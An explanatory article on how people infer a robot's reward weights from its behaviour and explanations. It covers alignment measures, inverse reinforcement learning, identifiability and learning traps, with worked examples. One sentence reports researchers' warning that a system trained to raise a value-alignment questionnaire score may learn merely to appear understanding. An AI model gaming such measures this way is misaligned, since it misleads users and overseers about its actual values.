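# How explanations shape a user's mental model of a robot's values, and whether interaction alone can correct misconceptions

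## What a robot's values are and how a user's picture of them is measured

A robot that plans its own actions usually has several competing goals. For example, driving straight across a muddy field may be ten minutes faster than going around it, but it dirties the load. People who work with such a robot form a picture of how it makes these trade-offs, both from watching it and from any messages it gives them about its plans. They rely on that picture when they approve a plan, step in, or leave the robot alone, and the picture can be wrong. Researchers in human-robot interaction and in explainable AI (the study of how to make automated decisions intelligible to people) ask whether working with the robot is enough to correct a wrong picture, or whether the robot has to state its goals explicitly.

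*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which a human commander works with three robot scouts that must find a safe path across an unknown map. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices that may be bombs, explore new ground and collect gold bricks. The commander cannot steer the scouts directly, but accepts or rejects the route each one proposes in every round. If all three proposed routes go straight past a suspicious device, the scouts may give almost no importance to bombs, they may give bombs a good deal of importance but time even more, or this particular device may be too far out of the way. The commander has to guess the reason because the right feedback depends on it.

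### Values as weights

In this line of research, a robot's *values* are the relative importance it gives to its goals. The word has a broader meaning in psychology, where values are priorities that guide a person's whole life across situations. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychological sense and treats the goals of a particular task as local expressions of values. A trade-off between minutes and gold bricks is much narrower, but it has the advantage that it can be written down.

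The usual way to do so starts by describing each possible plan with a few numbers, its *features*: how much time it saves, how many devices it investigates, and so on. Each feature gets a weight. The robot's *reward function*, the formula by which it scores a plan, multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results:

R = w · f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on how robots learn what people want, uses the same form, with the features summed over every step of the robot's path. The example below applies the formula to the four goals of the scout game, using invented numbers. Each feature runs from 0 to 1. Route A goes almost straight to the destination, and Route B detours past a suspicious device.

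| | Time saved | Bombs investigated | Ground explored | Resources collected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Route B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.59 |

A robot with these weights takes the detour. If the weights are changed to 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, it takes Route A, which now scores about 0.70 to the detour's 0.55. The four goals keep the same order of importance, but time outweighs the others by more than before.

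Only the ratios between the weights affect which plan scores highest. Doubling all four would double every plan's reward without changing the ranking, so researchers fix the scale by convention. In the scout game, the weights sum to 1. The formula also assumes that goals do not interact and that the tenth gold brick is worth as much as the first. This simplification is convenient because it reduces the robot's values to four numbers that a user can get right or wrong.

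### Three sets of weights

In many experiments the designers fix the robot's weights in advance. The scout game is more complicated, because the scouts are supposed to serve the commander's priorities but do not know them at the start. The commander receives a mission stated as four percentages. The scouts begin with equal weights and revise them after each acceptance or rejection. There are therefore three sets of weights at any moment, and they are easy to mix up.

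The user's true values, which Yuan and colleagues write as V_U, are the percentages in the mission. The robots' estimate of those values is V_UinM, "the user in the machine". The robots plan with this estimate, so it is also what they currently value. The user's estimate of the robots' current values is V_MinU, "the machine in the user".

Suppose the mission puts bombs first. After two rounds, the scouts' estimate still puts time first, but the commander believes they have learned that bombs come first. The scouts' error about the commander is separate from the commander's error about the scouts. The distance between V_UinM and V_U measures how well the robots have learned the person's values, while the distance between V_MinU and V_UinM measures how well the person understands the robots. Explanation or experience would have to close the second gap, which can happen even if the robots are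 wrong. A commander who sees that the scouts have the wrong priorities has an accurate picture of them and can tell what needs correcting.

Measuring this gap in a game where the robots are learning raises two problems. The robots' weights change during play, so a user's answer has to be compared with the weights at that moment, not at the end of the game. A user can also score well without understanding the robots. Someone who ignored the scouts and reported the mission's own percentages would score higher as the scouts learned the mission.

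### Mental models, explanations and interaction alone

Psychologists call a person's working picture of a system a *mental model*. A full mental model of a robot includes its values, what it can sense, what it can do and what its actions lead to. Users can confuse these parts. The scouts detect a device only when they come close enough, so a scout that walks past a bomb may not have noticed it, and a commander who concludes that bombs rank low may be mistaking a limit of the sensors for a low weight. A *misconception* about values is an error about the weights that would make the user predict or judge the robot wrongly, such as believing that the scouts put gold first when they put it last. An error of two percentage points in the weight on gold bricks hardly counts.

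An *explanation* is a message from the robot about its goals, its weights or its reasons for a plan. In the scout game, one group of participants saw each route drawn on the map with a caption such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory". This caption is not an explanation because it identifies the plan without giving a reason for it. Other groups also read, for example, that the route did well at saving time or that it gave up resources to do so.

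*Interaction alone* means watching the robot, judging its proposals and seeing the results, with no explanation. The commanders in the caption-only group worked this way. They knew the four goals and their own mission, could follow the map and the running scores, gave feedback in every round and saw what the scouts did next. Even so, their estimates of the scouts' values did not measurably improve over the game.

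To learn about values from behaviour, a person or a robot needs some assumption about how values lead to choices. The simplest would be that an agent always picks the option with the higher reward. Real choosers slip, and they slip more often when the options are close. The *noisily rational model*, which Yuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, builds this in. For a choice between two options A and B,

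P(choose B) = exp(β R(B)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

where β sets how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. In the table above Route B leads by 0.10; with β = 10 a noisily rational chooser takes it 73% of the time, and with β = 50 about 99% of the time. If the lead were 0.30, even β = 10 would give 95%.

The scouts use a version of this formula to interpret the commander. For each proposal, they compare team plans with and without it, and they assume the commander is more likely to accept the proposal the more its inclusion helps the mission. Users can apply the same reasoning to the robot. A user who sees it choose Route B has some reason to favour the weights under which Route B scores best.

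### Asking for the weights

The most direct way to learn what someone believes about a robot's weights is to ask them. Every second round, Yuan and colleagues asked participants to set four sliders, one per goal, to the importance they thought the scouts gave each goal. The sliders always summed to 100%, so moving one shifted the others in proportion unless the participant had locked them.

The sliders produce weights that can be compared directly with the robot's own. But the experimenter chooses the list of goals, so the sliders cannot detect a belief that is not on it, such as that the scouts are avoiding damage to themselves. A user who sets four sliders to 25% may also think the goals matter equally or may have no idea how much each one matters, and the sliders cannot show which. People are also not used to thinking in weights. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020)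 gives users' difficulty in stating weights directly as a main reason for having robots learn preferences from people's choices.

To turn the slider answers into a score, Yuan and colleagues kept only the order of the goals and computed *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four goals make six pairs. Say the scouts currently rank time first, then bombs, exploration and resources, and the commander's sliders put bombs above time but get the rest right. Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so

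tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 4/6 = 0.67

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings, and it averages 0 for unrelated ones. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.67 means that five pairs in six are in the right order, and a tau of 0.2 means that 60% are, only 10 percentage points more than expected from guessing. With four untied goals, a single answer can score only 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 or the negatives of these, so a tau of 0.2 must be an average over many people or games.

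In two of the scout game's seven missions, two goals are equally important. A tied pair has no correct order, so the conversion into percentages becomes approximate, and an estimate of 39% for one goal and 41% for the other can lose marks for a meaningless difference.

The bigger drawback of using ranks is that they ignore the sizes of the weights. The sets (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) have a tau of 1, although they send the robot down different routes. Other researchers compare the weights themselves. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes one common score, cosine similarity, which treats the two lists of weights as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way.

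### Asking about goals and behaviour in other ways

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed four measures that don't use sliders. Two are about features and two are about behaviour.

In a *free response*, the user describes in ordinary words what the robot is trying to achieve. This can reveal beliefs that no experimenter thought to list, including the imaginary goal of avoiding damage. However, somebody has to score the text, and omissions are hard to interpret. A user who never mentions exploration may think it has no weight, may have forgotten it, or may have found it too obvious to mention.

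*Feature sub-selection* gives the user a list of features and asks which ones the reward function contains. It is easy to score, but it tests only whether the user knows which features matter, not how much each one matters. It would reveal little in the scout game, because the introduction tells every participant the four goals. It would suit a household robot whose owner doesn't know whether noise affects its plans.

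With *preference elicitation*, the user sees alternative trajectories and picks the one the robot's reward function favours, without having to think in percentages. But a user who guesses between two options will be right half the time, and a badly chosen pair can't show whether the user understands the robot's values. If one route is faster, safer and richer in gold than the other, any positive weights favour it, so even a user who is badly wrong about the relative importance of speed, safety and gold will pick the right route.

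The *best demonstration* measure is more demanding because the user must produce the path with the highest reward. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, so the score uses *regret*, the amount of reward a choice loses compared with the best choice. If Route B is the best path, worth 0.59, and the user offers Route A, worth 0.49, the regret is 0.10. Dividing regret by a fixed range puts different tasks on the same scale. If the worst possible path is worth 0.09, the range is 0.50 and the normalised regret is 0.2. Sanneman and Shah subtract normalised regret from 1 so that higher scores are better, which gives this user a score of 0.8.

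Regret is a useful measure because it weighs errors by their consequences. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, which defines regret as a ratio of costs rather than a difference, argues for using it when a robot learns a person's weights, since different weights often produce similar or even identical best paths and users care about the path. The same fact is a drawback for studying a user's mental model, because low regret on one map may hide a wrong belief that will matter on the next.

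High regret is ambiguous too, because it can come from misunderstanding the weights or from difficulty planning with them. Yuan and colleagues estimate that planning for the scouts involves a game tree of about 10¹²⁶ possibilities, a thousand times their figure for chess. A commander who knew all four weights exactly could still fail to find the best plan, and the resulting high regret on a path-drawing test would wrongly suggest that the commander had misunderstood the scouts' values.

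The measures can give conflicting results. For example, two imaginary users each predict whether the robot will choose Route A or Route B, where the robot's weights are those in the table of routes (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10).

| User's estimate of the weights | Kendall's tau | Cosine similarity | Predicted route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.88 | A (wrong) | 0.10 |
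| 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 | B (right) | 0 |

The first user's picture is perfect according to tau, but the second user's is better according to cosine similarity and regret. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four alignment measures on people and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many scores. It found two: *feature alignment*, how closely the person's features and weights match the agent's, and *policy alignment*, how closely their choices of behaviour match. A study that reports only one kind of measure leaves the other part of the user's understanding untested, and an explanation that improves one part may not improve the other.

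### Measured and felt understanding

All the measures described so far compare the user's answer with a fact about the robot. Many studies instead ask people whether they feel they understand, which is easier but measures something different. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommender systems, measured the two separately. Objective understanding was the share of six test questions a participant got right, and subjective understanding was the participant's own rating on two statements.

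People's sense that they understand a system can differ greatly from their ability to predict what it will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict an AI system's decisions after seeing explanations, some of which the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. These ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with success at prediction (0.24 at most, which accounts for about 6% of the variation). When only 55% of the explanation content was correct, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when all of it was correct. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people reported more understanding and more trust once explanations accompanied the charts they were viewing. This is evidence about how people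 felt, but it doesn't establish whether any of them could have predicted the system better.

Questionnaires about values may also fail to show whether a user understands the robot's values. Hegemann and colleagues developed a careful one, with 13 statements such as "[This system/agent] knows why I prefer a certain action". Its scores respond to behaviour, as people who watched a car make a risky left turn rated it as less aligned with them than people who watched a careful turn. But the scale measures how close the system seems to the user's own values, which in the notation of the scout game is the felt distance between V_MinU and V_U. A user can feel very close to a robot whose actual weights are quite different. Hegemann and colleagues point out that users have no access to a system's internal objectives. They also warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to appear understanding,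 and they recommend pairing the scale with behavioural measures.

Researchers have seldom followed any of these measures through continuing interaction. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and found only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess alignment. One was Sanneman and Shah's factor analysis. The other mainly examined trust in teams where a robot could override its human partner. The reviewers conclude that how such interactions affect alignment "is not currently well understood". Two is probably an undercount, because the review included only computer-science papers that tried to define value alignment, and a robotics experiment can test users' predictions without using that phrase. Even the scout game, which does track the user's picture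 during the task, lasted only about sixteen rounds and an average of 21 to 32 minutes, depending on the group.

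## What a robot's behaviour can and cannot reveal about its values

A user who gets no explanations can learn about a robot's values only from its behaviour. How much the user can learn depends on the situations the robot faces and on what the user assumes about how values lead to choices. Even a user with perfect reasoning and memory can hold a misconception indefinitely if the robot always behaves as it would if the misconception were true.

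### Reasoning backwards from an action

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery robot crossing ground with patches of mud. The robot incurs a penalty for every step, and the penalty for crossing a patch of mud equals that of three steps. Suppose the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch. To learn something about mud from this, the user has to consider what the robot would have done if the penalty for mud were lower or higher. With no penalty, it would have gone straight through, while with a penalty equal to ten steps it would have taken the same detour. The detour is therefore strong evidence that the robot incurs a penalty for mud, but it gives the user little evidence of whether that penalty equals three steps or ten.

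Bayes' rule puts numbers on this comparison. Call the robot's true values w and some rival set of values w′. In the form that uses odds, the rule is

P(w′ | behaviour) / P(w | behaviour) = P(w′) / P(w) × P(behaviour | w′) / P(behaviour | w)

The user starts with some odds for w′ against w and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the behaviour under w′ divided by its probability under w. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Behaviour is *informative* when the ratio is far from 1, meaning the behaviour is much more likely under one set of values than the other.

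To compute these probabilities, the user needs a model of how the robot chooses, such as perfect choice or the noisily rational model. Computer scientists call inferring a reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, because reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour.

### How far people reason like this

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people make such inferences. Participants watched a dot, introduced as an intelligent alien, move through a small maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. When the animation paused, they rated how likely each place was to be the dot's goal. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap. Sometimes the dot went around the wall even though the gap was open, then reached a spot where its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. Participants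 then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. As in the mud example, the inference depended on a path that could have been taken but wasn't.

Models that combined Bayes' rule with noisily rational choice came close to the participants' average ratings. In the best model for the first experiment, which had 16 participants, the dot could occasionally change its goal, and the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97. A second group of 16 judged afterwards what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier moment, and the same model's correlation was 0.95. In a third experiment, 23 people saw up to four example paths and predicted how the dot would travel from a new starting point. The more often they had seen the dot go out of its way to pass through one spot, the more they expected it to do so again. A model with intermediate goals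 had a correlation of 0.96. The third task is the closest to a robot user's, because the user also has to apply a picture formed in old situations to new ones.

These correlations support Bayesian reasoning less strongly than they appear to. A much simpler rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached correlations of 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. All the models made similar predictions on most trials, and most of the evidence distinguishing them came from the trials with the gap. The simple rule failed badly only in the third experiment, where its correlation was 0.54.

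People's assumptions about how reliable an agent is also varied between experiments. The changing-goal model fit best with β = 2 in the first experiment and β = 0.5 in the second, so participants in the second seem to have assumed that the dot moved more randomly. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have caused this, since the second group had read that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". If one sentence of introduction can change what people assume about a dot, a robot's reputation or appearance could plausibly change what users assume about it.

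Picking one of three visible places is also much easier than estimating how a robot trades off four goals. The participants could see everything that mattered in the maze, but a user watching the scouts has to work out both what a scout wants and whether it has noticed the bomb. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to this harder problem with a model that jointly infers what an agent wants, believes and perceives.

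Jara-Ettinger argued in 2019 that people's everyday understanding of other minds works like inverse reinforcement learning, and Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, build their model of a robot's user on that view. Their earlier paper, however, describes one way people probably depart from the standard algorithm. At each step of the robot's path, the algorithm compares the robot's action with every alternative, whereas people think of only a few alternatives, which tend to follow from what they already believe. A user who is sure that mud is terrible will compare the robot's straight path with a long detour around all the mud, but won't consider a path that first avoids the mud and later crosses it, because that would make no sense if mud were terrible. The person watching may therefore rule out fewer possible values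 than the algorithm would from the same path.

### What a single path rules out

If the robot always picks the path with the highest reward, its choice of one path over another gives the user an inequality:

w · (f(chosen) − f(other)) ≥ 0

As before, f stands for a path's features and w for the weights. The inequality has a flat boundary that divides the possible weights into two halves. The user can discard every set of weights in the half where the other path would have scored higher. Researchers call the remaining half a *half-space constraint*. Each alternative path adds a constraint, and the weights that satisfy all of them fit the robot's behaviour equally well.

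For the delivery robot, the features are the number of mud patches crossed and the number of steps taken. Let a step have weight −1 and a patch of mud weight −c, so that c is the cost of mud in steps. Compared with the direct path, the detour has one patch of mud fewer and two steps more. The inequality becomes

(−c)(−1) + (−1)(2) = c − 2 ≥ 0

so mud costs at least two steps. There is no upper limit. Costs of 3, 10 and 1,000 steps all survive, and a second map with a two-step detour gives exactly the same inequality again.

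The user can find an upper limit on c only by seeing the robot cross mud. If avoiding a patch takes four extra steps and the robot goes straight through, then c is at most 4. On a grid where the robot moves only up, down, left and right, every detour adds an even number of steps, so maps with a single patch cannot narrow the range beyond 2 to 4. Maps with three patches in a row can narrow it further. A robot with c = 3 takes an eight-step detour around them, because crossing counts as nine steps, but crosses the mud if the detour is ten steps. These two choices put c between about 2.7 and 3.3. The user learns most when the robot's two best options are almost equally good.

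Lee and colleagues measure how informative a demonstration is (a stretch of behaviour shown so that the viewer can infer values from it) by the share of possible weights that remains consistent with it. Since only the ratios between weights matter, they treat each set of weights as a direction, or a point on a sphere. A path with the two-step detour is very informative by this measure because, combined with the inference that steps are penalised, it leaves only about 7% of all directions. But that 7% includes every penalty for mud from the equivalent of two steps to infinity. A user can therefore rule out most possible weights and still not know whether the robot would take four extra steps to avoid mud.

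### Ten maps with the same detour

The robot's true penalty for crossing mud and the lengths of the detours below come from the delivery example. The user's starting belief and the value of β are invented for illustration. The user thinks the penalty is either 10 steps or 3, with a 70% probability that it is 10. Every map has one patch of mud and a two-step detour, and the robot always takes the detour.

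A user who assumes the robot chooses perfectly would be certain that it takes the detour with either weight, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 70 to 30 however many maps the user sees. The gentler user model in the 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues gives the same result. It never rules out candidate weights completely, but it treats all weights that satisfy a constraint as equally good, and 3 and 10 both satisfy it.

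A user who assumes noisy choice does worse. With β = 1 and rewards measured in steps, the noisily rational model gives these chances of taking the detour:

P(detour | mud costs 3) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731

P(detour | mud costs 10) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.9997

Each detour therefore multiplies the odds for the wrong value by 0.9997 / 0.731, or about 1.37. Ten detours multiply the odds by about 23, from 2.3:1 to about 53:1, which leaves the user 98% sure of the wrong value.

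The robot doesn't blunder into mud by mistake, but the user assumes it makes errors of that kind. If entering mud were only as bad as taking three extra steps, a robot as noisy as the user assumes would enter it on about one map in four. The user never sees this happen and concludes that the robot strongly dislikes mud, which would follow if the assumption were true.

On the next map, avoiding the mud takes four extra steps, and the robot crosses the mud instead. A noisy robot would do this 73% of the time if the penalty for mud were 3, but only 0.25% of the time if it were 10. This one choice divides the odds that the penalty is 10 rather than 3 by about 296.

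| Belief that mud costs 10 steps | At the start | After ten two-step detours | After one crossing on a four-step map |
|---|---|---|---|
| User assumes perfect choice | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| User assumes noisy choice, β = 1 | 70% | 98% | 15% |

The four-step map was stronger evidence than the ten earlier maps combined. If it had come first, it would have lowered the second user's confidence from 70% to below 1%.

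The result would also be different if the robot were as noisy as this user assumes. It would cross the mud on 27% of the two-step maps, and each crossing would be about 800 times as probable under a cost of 3 as under a cost of 10. The chance of at least one crossing in ten maps would be 96%. The user would learn from these mistakes that the robot only mildly dislikes mud, which is hidden when the robot is perfectly consistent.

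### What unlimited observation can add

The user in the example saw eleven maps. Theorists have asked what an observer could learn from unlimited data, which depends more on how varied the situations are than on how many there are.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that fit a given *policy*, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does in every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as follows. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

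(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from state to state when the agent follows its policy and when it takes action a instead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards, so the inequality requires that no single change of action increases this expected total. This is the half-space constraint again, applied to all states and actions at once. Rewards of zero everywhere always satisfy it, because all actions are then equally good.

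Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that comes from observing an agent in only one environment. The first kind is harmless because adding the same amount to every state's reward, or doubling all the weights, never changes behaviour. The serious ambiguity arises when two different sets of preferences lead to the same behaviour in one environment, and observing the agent in new environments can remove it. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x, which doesn't show whether it also values a square y. After an experimenter moves the walls, the agent goes to y whenever x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which shows that the agent values y and roughly how much.

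An experimenter trying to learn a robot's values would provably need very few environments if they could redesign them at will, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Another experimenter, in a simulation, could only move walls on a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and method misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. In both cases the experimenter chose the environments, but a person working with a delivery robot usually gets whatever maps the deliveries require.

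*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data, for several models of choice. A perfect chooser reveals only which option is best. The frequency of a noisy chooser's mistakes also shows how far apart the options are in value. A user who saw the delivery robot take the two-step detour on 73% of a very large number of maps could calculate that mud costs exactly 3, but only if they knew that β was 1. A robot with a mud cost of 10 and β = 1/8 would also take the detour 73% of the time, so on these maps a careful robot with a mild dislike of mud looks the same as a careless robot with a strong one. Maps with a four-step detour separate the two, since the careful robot crosses the mud on 73% of them and the careless one on 32%.

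Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows β. Suppose the robot got a bonus every time it entered a certain room and lost the same amount on leaving. With a suitable adjustment for discounting, this would not change its behaviour. It is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain by counting why observers cannot detect potential shaping in a single environment. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities of the actions in each state must sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few to determine the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however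 rich the data are.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows how a noisy agent behaves in two sufficiently different environments can work out its rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact algebraic test of whether two environments differ enough.

In these theorems, every state can have its own reward. A user who knows that only mud and steps count has a much easier problem, because they only need to find the ratio between the two weights. The wider ambiguity returns when the user isn't sure which features count. If every patch of mud is also in the shade, the user can't tell from any number of deliveries whether the robot is avoiding mud or shade.

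Skalse and colleagues point out that an ambiguity does no harm if it changes no prediction. The user who believes the penalty for mud is 10 predicts the robot's behaviour correctly on every map with a two-step detour, but goes wrong on the first map with a four-step detour. The problem can be worse when rewards depend on where an action happens to lead. Skalse and colleagues prove that the old data may then put no limit on the rewards the observer infers wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. But a user needn't know the weights exactly to predict well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good transfer to new ones even when they don't determine the reward function completely.

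### When interaction can correct an error

Suppose the robot's true values are w and the user favours the wrong values w′. Interaction alone cannot correct the error if the user's model of how the robot chooses makes everything it does, on every map the user sees, equally probable under w and w′. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so more experience does not change the relative odds of w and w′. For a user who assumes the robot always chooses the best path, this happens when the robot's path is always the single best one under both sets of values. Interaction also cannot help a user who initially gives the true values a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

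In all other cases, the outcome depends on the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over the maps that actually come up and what the robot actually does on them:

D = average of log [ P(behaviour | w) / P(behaviour | w′) ]

In the long run, the user's odds move towards the true values if D is positive and away from them if D is negative. When the user has a correct model of how the robot chooses, D cannot be negative, and it is positive if the two sets of values predict different behaviour on some map that keeps coming up. A user considering several wrong sets of values needs D to be positive for each of them.

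A wrong model of choice removes this guarantee, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the assumed models seldom hold exactly in practice. For the user who wrongly assumes that the delivery robot is noisy, a two-step map contributes −0.31 to the average and a four-step map contributes +5.69, so one crossing on a four-step map cancels about eighteen detours on two-step maps. This user will get closer to the truth over time only if more than about one map in nineteen is a four-step map, whereas a user who correctly assumes perfect choice needs to see only one such map.

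## Why users often miss the evidence that would correct them

The delivery robot's user could learn from a single revealing map because they saw everything the robot did, they already considered the true penalty possible, and the robot's weights stayed the same. Real users often lack one or more of these advantages, so a map that should settle the question may not change their minds.

### Plans that nobody carries out

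A user who approves or rejects plans also decides which ones they will see in action. Suppose a scout proposes a route close to a suspicious device. The commander rejects it, thinking the scout means to hurry past to save time, when in fact it would have stopped to investigate. The commander still learns from the proposal that the scout preferred this route to others. But only the scout's behaviour at the device would have exposed the mistake, and because the route was rejected, the commander never sees it. In the next round the commander has the same belief and the same reason to reject.

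Game theorists call the general case a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* as a situation in which each player does the best they can given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, so the players can repeat the game forever without observing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

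An invented example shows that the user needn't be very wrong. Say that approving the route gains 1 point if the scout investigates the device and loses 5 if it doesn't, while rejecting it gains and loses nothing. If the commander thinks the scout will investigate with probability p, approval is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5

which is positive only if p is above 5/6. A commander who is 80% sure that the scout will do the right thing still rejects the route, and is still 80% sure after the hundredth rejection.

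This calculation ignores the value of learning how the scout behaves. If the scout always behaves the same way, the commander can learn this from one approval. If the same choice comes up in all sixteen rounds of a game, a trial in the first round loses the 80% commander 0.2 points on average but gains an expected 0.8 × 15 = 12 points later. Even at p = 0.3 the trial is worthwhile, with an average loss of 3.2 points and an expected later gain of 4.5. So the false belief survives only if the commander doesn't look ahead or can't accept even one bad outcome, which would be reasonable with real bombs.

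Errors in the robot's favour are easier to correct. A commander who overestimates how much the scouts care about bombs approves the route and soon discovers the mistake. Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. After one bad experience, people avoid whatever caused it and never learn whether the experience was typical. Denrell extends the theory in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to learners who still choose the disliked option, but less often.

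### Learning traps

A *learning trap* is a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, produced one in the laboratory with 101 people who played beekeepers. The cartoon bees differed in four visible features, such as spotted or striped bodies and two or six legs. Bees with one combination of two features were dangerous, and the rest were friendly. Participants earned 2 cents for harvesting honey from a friendly bee, lost 10 for harvesting from a dangerous one, and earned nothing for avoiding a bee. One group found out whether each bee was dangerous even if they avoided it, while the other found out only about bees they harvested from.

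In a test without feedback after 64 trials, the group that had received full feedback chose correctly on 81.5% of trials and the other group on 71.5%. The second group's choices were also closer to a single-feature rule, such as avoiding every spotted bee. Someone who follows that rule never gets stung but also doesn't discover that half of the spotted bees are friendly.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task. A learner that received feedback only on the bees it approached developed a bias, while one that received just as much feedback on randomly chosen bees did not. The biased learner had enough evidence overall, but none about the bees it misjudged.

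A robot's supervisor could make the same mistake. Suppose a delivery robot drives carefully on dry slopes but spills its load on wet ones because it can't sense water. The supervisor sees one spill, decides that the robot doesn't care about the load, and rejects every route with a slope. The robot then never drives on dry slopes, where its careful driving would challenge this judgement.

The trap is hard to prevent. In *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), people fell into it despite several interventions designed to help them. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) used a version with three features and at least 75 people in each of six groups, which differed in the feedback and the order of the first 24 bees. In the misleading order, participants met a dangerous bee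 before they had seen all the safe kinds, so one feature seemed to explain the danger. In the helpful order, they met every safe kind first. The table gives the share of participants who followed each rule in the final test; the rest followed neither.

| Order of the first bees | Full feedback: correct rule | Full feedback: one-feature rule | Approached bees only: correct rule | Approached bees only: one-feature rule |
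|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72% | 5% | 48% | 21% |
| Misleading | 72% | 8% | 40% | 43% |
| Helpful | 84% | 4% | 54% | 29% |

More practice doesn't seem to free people once they are in the trap. In two experiments in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), trapped participants did another 64 trials alone, and none of the 19 in either experiment learned the correct rule. Other trapped participants could also see the choices of a partner, actually a computer program, that followed the correct rule. Of the 25 people who saw only the choices, a third learned the rule. In the next experiment, 25 people also read a description of the partner's rule, and 80% learned it. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments in which difficulty inferring the partner's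 rule from its choices was again a key obstacle.

A robot's user is in a similar position, since they also see choices and have to work out what lies behind them. The parallel isn't exact, because the partner's rule was about bees and participants could copy it, which some did even when it was wrong. When the partner followed a different one-feature rule, its choices and the participant's own experience together gave enough information to work out the correct rule. Over 30% of trapped participants did this after reading the partner's rule, but more than 15% only replaced their own mistaken rule with the partner's.

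### Features the user never considers

The beekeepers could see all the features, even if they ignored some, but a robot's user may never have thought of a feature that the robot weighs. When that feature affects the robot's behaviour, the user will probably attribute the behaviour to a feature they do know about.

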